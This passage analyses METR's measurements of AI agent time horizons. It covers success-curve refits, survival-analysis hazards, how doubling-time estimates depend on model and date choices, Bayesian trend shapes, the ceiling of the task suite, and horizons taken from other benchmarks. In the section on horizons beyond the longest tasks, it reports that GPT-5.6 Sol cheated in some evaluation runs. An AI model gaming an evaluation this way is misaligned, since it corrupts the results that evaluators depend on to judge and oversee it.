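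On this reading, each doubling on METR's plot is a fixed step in ability, converted into minutes at the average rate for the whole suite. The doubling time is then about right over a long period but can be badly wrong for models whose true horizons are between 2 and 30 minutes. The close match doesn't independently confirm METR's doubling time, because one of the two rescaling constants sets the number of doublings per unit of ability, and Nguyen and Fithian chose it to fit METR's points. The match does support the trend's exponential shape, which they don't dispute.

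### Half-lives and falling hazards

Another group of refits uses survival analysis to infer from the success curve what happens while an agent works. The central quantity in survival analysis is the hazard, the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next moment.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate would then decline exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. Doubling a task's length would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

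This model describes each agent with only one number, so the ratios between an agent's horizons at different success rates are fixed. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, as it is for a chain of steps with a constant error rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. If horizons double every seven months, agents would complete tasks of any given length with 99% reliability about four years after they complete them with 50% reliability.

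Ord judged from METR's charts that this curve fitted about as well as the logistic, with one fewer parameter, and asked for a formal test. He had already noticed that it did not seem to fit human performance. METR's human baseliners succeeded about 50% of the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

Gus Hamilton carried out such a test in January 2026 with the next simplest curve in survival analysis, the Weibull:

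chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long a task an agent can manage, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people.

Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, where he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. The finding that k was significantly below 1 for every model persuaded him. The better fit alone would not have, because adding an adjustable number to a curve never makes its best fit worse.

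The table compares three curves for an invented agent with a one-hour horizon. The logistic curve uses the average slope from METR's original suite, and the Weibull curve uses a shape parameter of 0.6.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 87% | 80% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 23% | 20% |
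| 8 hours | 0.4% | 14% | 9% |

The logistic and Weibull curves are hard to tell apart at middling success rates, and Hamilton found that the logistic fitted METR's data slightly better overall. The curves differ far more at high success rates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon from the Weibull fit is a twentieth of the one from the logistic fit. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

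Whether the hazard rises or falls matters less for the doubling time than whether k stays the same across models, because a constant k keeps the 50% and 80% horizons growing at the same rate. Ord reports that k changed little as models improved, and that the gains came from changes in the other parameter, which lowered the hazard at all times. He had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other models, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Its estimated k was similar to theirs, which puzzled him, and he attributed this to how little data there is for any one model.

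### Why a success curve cannot show the hazard within a task

Hamilton and Ord took a k below 1 to mean that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. But METR's runs compare short tasks with other, longer tasks rather than following one task over time, and the tasks also differ in how error-prone they are. Ord had noted in a 2025 footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could look like a falling hazard, and Zhao later proved this.

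Combining tasks with different hazards can make the overall hazard appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are error-prone, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the other half have a half-life of 4 hours. At 30 minutes, the agent succeeds on 25% of the error-prone tasks and 92% of the others, which averages 58%. If the overall hazard were constant, the success rate at one hour would be the square of this, or 34%. It is actually 45%, because the agent fails nearly all the error-prone tasks at that length, so the success rate depends mostly on the others, whose hazard is low.

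Zhao shows that a suitable mixture of constant hazards can reproduce any logistic success curve with a slope of up to 0.69 per doubling. Curves meet this condition when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most of METR's recent models. Such mixtures can also reproduce any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less. Mixtures of rising hazards can produce these curves too, so the fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within tasks. Hamilton's k of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises as an agent works, and no amount of additional data of the same kind would settle which.

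Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a 30-minute task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. In the invented case, both have a 45% chance. So the curve for two successes is the ordinary curve shifted one doubling toward shorter tasks. The curves are less than one doubling apart if the hazard rises within tasks and more than one if it falls. For a Weibull curve with shape k, the distance is 1/k doublings.

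Zhao measured this distance in METR's public runs from both suites. Two runs that METR launched together might fail together because of a shared technical fault, which would make the distance look too small. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, where there were enough of them. The table gives the distance in doublings for some of the stronger models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

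| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | too few pairs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not in the data | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

For all five TH1.0 models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the interval lies entirely below one doubling, which suggests that the hazard rises within tasks. On TH1.1, the same is true for three of the five models with enough pairs from different batches. No model's interval in the main analyses lies entirely above one doubling, so the runs provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks.

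The case for rising hazards is much less secure than the proof. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with human baselines, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below one, even with all pairs of runs. The analysis also assumes a logistic success curve, repeated runs that are independent once the task is fixed, and the same mix of easy and error-prone tasks at every length. METR's data can't confirm these assumptions. Zhao found no extra correlation between runs in the same batch, but the test would detect a true correlation of 0.1 only about one time in ten. Random errors in the human times would bias the estimates against finding a rising hazard.

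Even if all of this holds, a distance below one doubling reflects hazards within tasks only if a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, and METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Longer tasks may instead be harder for agents than their extra human time suggests, with no change in risk as the agent works. Zhao suggests an experiment that could distinguish these explanations, in which agents repeatedly attempt shorter and longer versions of one task and researchers plant errors along the way to see whether the agents recover.

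Zhao's mixtures all produce the same success curve, so they don't change a measured 50% horizon. But a forecaster can't use METR's curves to argue that agents that survive the first few hours of a long project will probably finish it.

### The effect on the trend

Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4 at 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released 1,059 days later, had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's corrected fit. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 180, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 141 days. The table shows how this figure changes if only the newer model's horizon does:

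| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 15 hours (12 hours inflated by a quarter, the most METR's mistake could add) | 136 days |
| 12 hours (METR's corrected fit) | 141 days |
| 9 hours (perfect results below 15 minutes) | 150 days |
| 8.4 hours (shared slope) | 152 days |
| 7.8 hours (35% cut, the largest among Barry's alternatives) | 154 days |
| 5.8 hours (shared slope, private tasks only) | 164 days |

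The largest change from the choice of curve alone lengthens the doubling time by only 9%, because a 35% cut in the horizon removes 0.6 of the 7.5 doublings. These figures are approximate, because a different curve would also change GPT-4's horizon. The last row combines two defensible choices, leaving out the public tasks and using a shared slope, which together halve the horizon.

Over the shorter period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, a 35% cut lengthens the doubling time from 97 to 117 days, similar to the effect of correcting for noisy task lengths.

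Because the newest models have flatter slopes, the 80% horizon has also grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, though the two grew at the same rate up to early 2025. The 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 156 days, while the 50% horizon doubled every 97 days. This comparison is rough because the 15-minute figure comes from the older suite and from a fit that penalized steep slopes. But the penalty generally lowered 80% horizons, so correcting the older figure would probably make the growth slower still. If the fit gives every model the same slope, both horizons must double at the same rate, which is every 113 days if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon stays at one hour. How fast agents improved in 2025 therefore depends partly on whether the newest models' slopes are really flatter.

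GPT-4's 4-minute horizon, at the start of the trend, is also uncertain because it lies on the flat stretch of the conversion curve. The doubling time up to Claude Opus 4.6 would be 125 days if GPT-4's true horizon were 2 minutes, and 163 days if it were 8 minutes. Halving or doubling GPT-4's horizon therefore changes the doubling time more than any of Barry's alternative curves for Claude Opus 4.6 does.

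## Fitting the trend, and what the 2026 measurements add

METR needs about a thousand runs to measure one model's time horizon, but each horizon is only one point in the trend. The TH1.1 trend has only 11 frontier models, so the doubling time depends a lot on which models are included, where the fitted line starts and what shape it has.

### Which models and dates enter

A model enters the trend only if its measured horizon beats every earlier one. This rule selects for lucky measurements, because among several equally good models, the one with the luckiest score is the most likely to set a record. If luck raised all the points by about the same amount, the doubling time would not change. But the newest models have the widest confidence intervals, so luck probably raises their points more, which would make the measured doubling time slightly too short.

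Some leading models are missing from the trend. On its page of current measurements, METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its measurements as a complete record of the most capable models. If an unmeasured model would have set a record, the gain appears in the trend under a later model and date.

METR dates each model by the day its developer announced it. The original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested later models that OpenAI describes as equivalent and gave them the original release dates. If these substitutes are more capable than the originals, the early horizons are overestimated, and so is the doubling time.

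The start of the line matters much more. The table below keeps Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025) as the last model and changes only the first. All horizons are from TH1.1, before the March 2026 correction.

| First model | Released | Horizon | Doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 151 days |
| GPT-4 (later version) | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 116 days |
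| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 93 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 113 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 188 days |

The doubling time varies by a factor of two, although the suite and the last model are the same in every row. The horizon hardly grew between March 2023 and May 2024, then grew twelvefold in the next nine months. A line that starts after this pause is therefore steeper. The last two rows cover only a few months each and mean little by themselves. A regression is less erratic than these two-point estimates, but it also depends heavily on the start date when it covers only a year or two.

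The same pause explains an apparent contradiction between published doubling times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time on METR's original suite at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's later figure on the same suite, for models since 2024, was 109 days, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year.

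Greenblatt's figure for 2024 is close to the one implied by the rise from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (8.5 minutes) to o1 (39 minutes, December 2024). That period includes six months in which the record barely rose. METR's line begins with models released in 2024, so it excludes most of those months. It also includes Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after Greenblatt wrote.

### Whether growth sped up in 2024

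Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility of a speed-up in 2025, partly because of o3. Its 110-minute horizon was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and it stayed above the trend when they gave partial credit.

That p-value is weaker evidence of a break than it looks, because anyone watching for one will check every new model. If a dozen models each have a 0.6% chance of looking that unusual, the chance that at least one of them does is about 7%. People also chose 2024 as the date of the break after seeing the plot, and an ordinary significance test doesn't allow for that. On HCAST and RE-Bench alone, Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was only about 20% faster than the trend since 2019, and they treated the two trends as agreeing.

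Models released later are a fairer test of the trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every 212 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 3 hours. Doubling every four months would have given about 7 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR measured 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Even the estimate that combines a shared slope with private tasks, 5.8 hours, is well above the 212-day forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also already above the long-run trend line, so a return to that line would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of less than 3 hours.

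Forecasters who knew the measurements well did not expect this pace either. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster who now works at METR revisits a mid-January 2026 guess that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, the forecaster considered the guess much too conservative. In an informal poll, ten to twelve METR staff gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours.

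Some evidence beyond METR's time horizons also supports a speed-up. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI did not see the same speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be hard to detect. The speed-up therefore looks real for the kind of work in METR's suite, but it may not extend much further.

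METR's published horizons follow Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores almost exactly, so if METR's trend bends in 2024, ability on these tasks bends too. The flat stretch in the conversion curve, which models were passing through in 2024, therefore does not explain the speed-up.

It is harder to tell whether the growth rate has changed for good. Developers increased their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly from a low base, which they cannot keep doing once it takes up a large share of their computing power. If that increase caused the speed-up, growth should slow again. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months, followed by a return to seven months, would leave horizons about ten times as long as under an unbroken seven-month trend, or about two years ahead of it.

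A dispute in November 2026 over another measure shows how much the choice of models can affect a fitted trend. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. With only public models in the chart, the data could also be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the growth rate. The evidence against that reading comes from Anthropic's unreleased models.

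dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with other subsets of models and other trend lines. A jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the points well. METR's time-horizon trend has only public models, so it offers even less help in telling a jump from a bend.

### The shape of the trend

When METR compared trends, linear and hyperbolic curves fitted much worse than an exponential, and GPT-4 shows why. One can draw a simple curve of each kind through GPT-2 (2 seconds, February 2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes, February 2025) and see what it implies for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023:

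| Curve | Implied horizon of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Linear (the same number of minutes every year) | 40 minutes |
| Exponential | 5.3 minutes |
| Hyperbolic (infinite at a finite date) | 6 seconds |

METR measured 5.4 minutes on the original suite. A straight line through the two end points rises by ten minutes a year from the beginning, which is far too fast for the early models. The hyperbola stays at a few seconds for years, then rises steeply and becomes infinite about a day after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

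METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would look exponential at first and then level off. It has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data could move the fitted ceiling enormously.

The comparison rules out curves that are badly wrong over six years, but not a line that bends slightly on the logarithmic scale, and a slight bend changes a forecast greatly. An independent analyst examined this in February 2026 with a Bayesian model, which uses the data to update explicit prior assumptions about every unknown number. The analyst estimated the parameters for agents, tasks and the trend together, whereas METR fits the horizons first and then the trend.

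Each task's difficulty is the typical value for its length plus a random amount, as in Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model, but here the typical value rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks can also differ in how sharply they separate strong agents from weak ones, whereas METR lets the slope vary by agent.

One standard deviation of the random part changes a task's difficulty as much as multiplying its length by 4.7. So about one in six one-hour tasks is at least as hard for agents as a typical task of nearly five hours, and about one in forty is at least as hard as a typical 22-hour task.

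The analyst then let ability follow four paths over time. A straight line in ability gives an exponential trend in the horizon. The quadratic and power-law paths both gave faster-than-exponential trends, and the last path levelled off. All four fitted the TH1.1 results about equally well. The average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual result was 0.067 for each, and their scores for predicting results left out of the fit were also very close.

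A METR researcher objected that the data go back to 2019, and that the other shapes probably wouldn't fit the earlier models. The analyst added the models from the original suite and refitted all four shapes, which still fit about equally well. But the older models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well, and the analyst did not fit a line with a break in it. The re-analysis therefore doesn't show whether the speed-up was gradual or sudden.

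If ability levels off, the horizon almost never reaches one working month, while on the other three paths it eventually passes any length. The analyst estimated when the horizon would reach 125 years at 80% success, the level at which AI Futures, a forecasting group, expects AI to automate coding. An even mix of the two faster-than-exponential paths gives an average date of June 2030 or April 2031, depending on the definition of 80% success. Doubling every four months from the same starting points would take until 2031 or 2033. Forecasters cannot tell from the measurements which of the four paths is right, so their choice depends on what they believed beforehand.

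### Two meanings of 80% success

The two dates in each pair come from two definitions of the 80% time horizon. The first is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. The second is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a random task of that length. The second is shorter, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on an average one-hour task, a 97% chance on an easy one and a 30% chance on a hard one. If the three kinds are equally common, its chance on a random one-hour task is 69%. At 50% success, the effects of easy and hard tasks cancel out, so the two definitions agree.

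At 80% the analyst found a gap of roughly an order of magnitude:

| Model | Average task | METR's published figure | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 min | 15 min | 0.8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 min | 42 min | about 5 min |

The analyst thought METR's method corresponded roughly to the average task. Since users care about random tasks, METR's 80% horizons would then be far too long for practical purposes.

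A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the hard one-hour tasks already lower the fitted success rate at one hour. The analyst agreed that the description of METR's method had been wrong, but still thought the random-task horizon was the right one to use. The analyst also thought any estimate of that horizon would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

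A statistician who works with METR had independently built a similar Bayesian model that also used the random-task definition. For recent leading models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The difference probably comes from tasks whose lengths are only estimates. The analyst had treated every recorded length as exact, so errors in the estimates looked like extra variation in difficulty, which shortens the random-task horizon. The statistician handled estimated and timed tasks separately.

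The longer figures seem more credible, because METR's March 2026 refits also mostly lengthened its 80% horizons.

The dispute over how to define the 80% horizon matters little for the doubling time. If tasks vary equally in difficulty at every length, changing the definition divides every model's 80% horizon by the same number. Dividing by 20 would still delay the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about a year and a half, because a factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, at four months per doubling.

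### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

In 2026, the task suite became the main obstacle to measuring time horizons. None of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already acknowledged that the new suite had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

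On such a suite, agents with very different horizons get similar results. The table gives the chances of success for agents with a slope of 0.4, about that of Claude Opus 4.6:

| 50% horizon | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 88% | 69% | 60% |
| 64 hours | 92% | 77% | 69% |
| 128 hours | 94% | 83% | 77% |

If the five longest tasks all took 16 hours, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would pass 2.5 of them on average, and an agent with a 64-hour horizon would pass 3.4. A fourfold increase in the horizon, which takes eight months at four months per doubling, would mean passing about one more task.

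Once an agent passes most of the long tasks, its horizon comes from extending the fitted curve to task lengths with no results. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks. Its log-odds of success fall from 2.20 to 1.39 over three doublings of task length, or 0.27 per doubling. At that rate, they reach zero after another 5.1 doublings, so the 50% horizon is 280 hours.

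If the same agent succeeded on 75% of the eight-hour tasks instead of 80%, its horizon would be 64 hours. If it kept the 80% but succeeded on 92% of the one-hour tasks, its horizon would be 123 hours, less than half the original figure, even though its results had improved. METR's fit uses tasks of every length and varies less than a line through two points, but it has to extrapolate in the same way.

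The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.6's runs from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That is a span of 2.7 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

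"At least 16 hours" is also hard to use in a regression. If the true horizon is longer, entering it as exactly 16 hours makes the estimated doubling time too long. Leaving the model out ends the trend before the period people most want to know about.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated in some runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. It does not consider any of these figures robust.

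Rescoring a run turns a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass, and near the ceiling a small change in success rates is enough to multiply the horizon. The three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol would give doubling times of 4.6, 2.6 and 2.0 months, measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to June 2026, when METR published the GPT-5.6 Sol figures. The scoring rule therefore matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol than any choice of success curve does for Claude Opus 4.6.

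### The four-month figure and METR's longer tasks

During 2026, "about four months" became the commonly quoted doubling time. AI Futures gave 4 to 4.5 months in April, the UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in May, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in June. These figures rely on METR's measurements, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

They also may not describe the same trend. The Institute's figure of 4.2 months is for METR's 80% horizon. That horizon doubled only about every five months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, so the Institute's figure probably reflects a different choice of models. At 50% success, METR's January figures give a doubling time of 131 days, or about four months, for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The reliability level and start date largely determine the doubling time, so a figure of four months is incomplete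 without them.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the later four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, whose headline figure was seven months. The horizon grows by a factor of 8 a year at four months per doubling, compared with 3.3 at seven months.

METR addressed the ceiling on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America reports that METR still finds an exponential trend for some capabilities. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on the technology outlet The Information, reports that the latest models can complete tasks of about a working week. These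 models include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it fits the earlier measurements fairly well. To grow from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to 40 hours in 556 days, the horizon has to double every 105 days, or 3.4 months. But the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. If tasks recorded at 40 hours really take people 20, the doubling time over the same period is 129 days.

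The new figure also cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026, because the answer depends on the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. With METR's estimate of 12 hours, the doubling time rose from 97 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 to 121 days between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so growth slowed. Barry's correction for noisy task lengths reduces the estimate to 7.6 hours. The doubling time then falls from 118 days in the first period to 88 days in the second, so growth sped up.

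## Horizons computed from existing benchmarks in other domains

The doubling times measured on METR's tasks could be peculiar to software and related work. In July 2025, METR researchers, including Thomas Kwa, looked for the same trend in other domains. They ran almost no new tests and instead computed time horizons from nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. The study reflects the models of early and mid-2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, so its horizons are long out of date, but its comparison between domains is still useful.

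### From a score to a horizon

The success curve is the one METR uses for its own suite, with an extra term for guessing:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ( b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

As before, h is the agent's 50% horizon, b is the slope and t is the task length. The new parameter, c, is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is one quarter for a question with four options and zero for a free-response question. An agent should therefore score 62.5% on four-option questions whose length equals its horizon, with 12.5 of those percentage points coming from guessing.

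Unlike METR's own data, public leaderboards often give only an overall percentage, or separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions. Where METR had scores for single tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted h and b in the usual way. When only an overall score was available, METR set b to 0.6, the average on its original suite, because one score can't determine two unknowns. It then searched for the h at which the curve, averaged over the benchmark's task lengths, predicts the agent's score.

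OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, such as adding page numbers to a document. *OSWorld* (2024) reports that people needed a median of 112 seconds and got 72% of the tasks right. METR divides the human time by the success rate, which gives the average total time people would spend if they tried a task one after another until somebody succeeded. This raises the median to 155 seconds. According to Epoch AI, the best system in the spring of 2025 scored 42.5%. If every task had the median length, that score would put the horizon at about 109 seconds, half a doubling below 155 seconds.

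The assumed slope hardly affects the level of the horizon here, because the score is close to 50%, but it strongly affects the estimated growth. According to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, OSWorld scores have risen from less than 10% to almost 70%. In the same simplified calculation, this means the horizon doubled 5.1 times with a slope of 0.6 but only 2.5 times with a slope of 1.2, which makes the doubling time twice as long.

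METR tried the shortcut on its own suite, where it could compare the results with the full method. The two methods' horizons differed by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. This only weakly tests the assumed slope of 0.6, because 0.6 is the average slope for that suite.

### What a wrong slope does on LiveCodeBench

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, is a harder test. It has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems, which METR rated at about 8, 20 and 40 minutes, so METR could estimate the slope and also see the effect of assuming 0.6. The estimated slope is much steeper. METR remarks that the two slopes would match if the hard problems took people about 40 times as long as the easy ones instead of five times, which implies an estimated slope of about 1.4 on METR's time ratings.

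The table shows the consequences for two hypothetical agents released a year apart. The benchmark has equal numbers of 8-, 20- and 40-minute problems, and the true slope is 1.4.

| | Earlier agent | Later agent | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 29% | 75% | |
| True horizon | 10 min | 40 min | 6 months |
| Horizon with an assumed slope of 0.6 | 6 min | 75 min | 3.3 months |

On a flat success curve, only a very long horizon can produce a score of 75%, so the shortcut overestimates the later agent's horizon and underestimates the earlier one's. In METR's own check, the shortcut converted o4-mini's high score on LiveCodeBench into a far longer horizon than earlier models had, when the actual horizon was only somewhat longer, so the estimated trend was too steep. If the true slope is below 0.6, the shortcut makes growth look too slow instead.

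METR's published trend for LiveCodeBench uses the full fit and avoids this error. There was no way to check for it on OSWorld, where METR calls its uncertainty high. METR puts task-level results for OSWorld, WebArena and MATH at the top of its list of data worth collecting.

### Results by domain

METR fitted a flexible trend line to the frontier models in each domain. It calculated the doubling time from how long the trend took to rise from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of the benchmark's task lengths. If the data didn't cover that whole range, METR used part of it.

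| Domain | Data | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | roughly 50–200 min | 2–6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, Mock AIME | roughly 50–200 min | 2–6 months (Mock AIME: about 3) |
| Contest programming | LiveCodeBench | roughly 50–200 min | 2–6 months |
| Software and research | METR's own suite | about 100 min | about 4 months since 2024 |
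| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | — | about 20 months |

The growth rate on METR's own suite is in the middle of the range across domains, so the suite's fast growth since 2024 was not an outlier. Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every domain, and METR found no sign of stagnation.

Computer use has the shortest horizons by far. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at four months per doubling, and METR also describes the domain as about two years behind. Part of the reason may be that agents misclick. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after a correct plan. But horizons were just as short on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it.

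METR calculated the driving figure differently, using reports of how far Tesla owners drove before they had to take over. It converted distance into time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the risk of failure is constant, the 50% horizon is the average time between interventions multiplied by ln 2, so an average of 60 minutes gives a horizon of 42 minutes. Owners may use the system only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead. The 20-month doubling time therefore describes Tesla's system, and not necessarily the best self-driving systems.

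### Where longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if agents fail more often on longer tasks. To test this, METR fitted a slope for each model and excluded a benchmark if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At that slope, a rise in an agent's score from 50% to 60% triples its horizon, so ordinary noise in the scores would obscure any trend.

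Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, failed the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are 1 and 45 minutes, the slope is only about 0.15. Extrapolating at that slope gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour.

METR first suspected that the long videos contained a lot of irrelevant footage. It therefore ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, whose annotators had marked the segments needed for each answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. So the length of the relevant footage hardly matters either. METR's explanation is that questions about long videos take no more reasoning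 steps than questions about short ones. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long they need to answer a question, too.

Price is no better as a proxy for time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relation to a job's price, even though more expensive jobs should take longer and be harder for agents. In METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why. Since the jobs resemble the work in METR's own suite, the most likely explanation is that price is only weakly related to working time, but nobody has timed people on the jobs to check.

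On GPQA Diamond, the relation between time and difficulty weakened as models improved. Longer questions were clearly harder for GPT-4 Turbo but barely harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR dropped individual models with slopes below 0.25, so the benchmark provides the least evidence about the models at the end of the trend. METR wants to investigate whether errors in the answer key are one cause. A model that can answer nearly every question would fail mainly on the faulty ones, and there is no reason to expect those to be longer. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who proposes a new time-horizon benchmark publish plots that let readers check the relation, which would expose cases like these.

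### Where the human times came from

Few benchmark developers time people at all. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of long tasks for agents from August 2026, makes this the main obstacle to applying METR's method more widely: *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls for more benchmarks that report human times, not just for more benchmarks. METR had to piece together the times for its 2025 study from whatever it could find:

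| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Average of two experts' times, supplied with the benchmark |
| MATH | Kwa's own attempts at 28 problems, of which he solved 24 |
| Mock AIME | The exam's time limit, divided among the questions by assumption |
| LiveCodeBench | Kwa's rough times from practising for job interviews |
| OSWorld, WebArena | Recorded human attempts |

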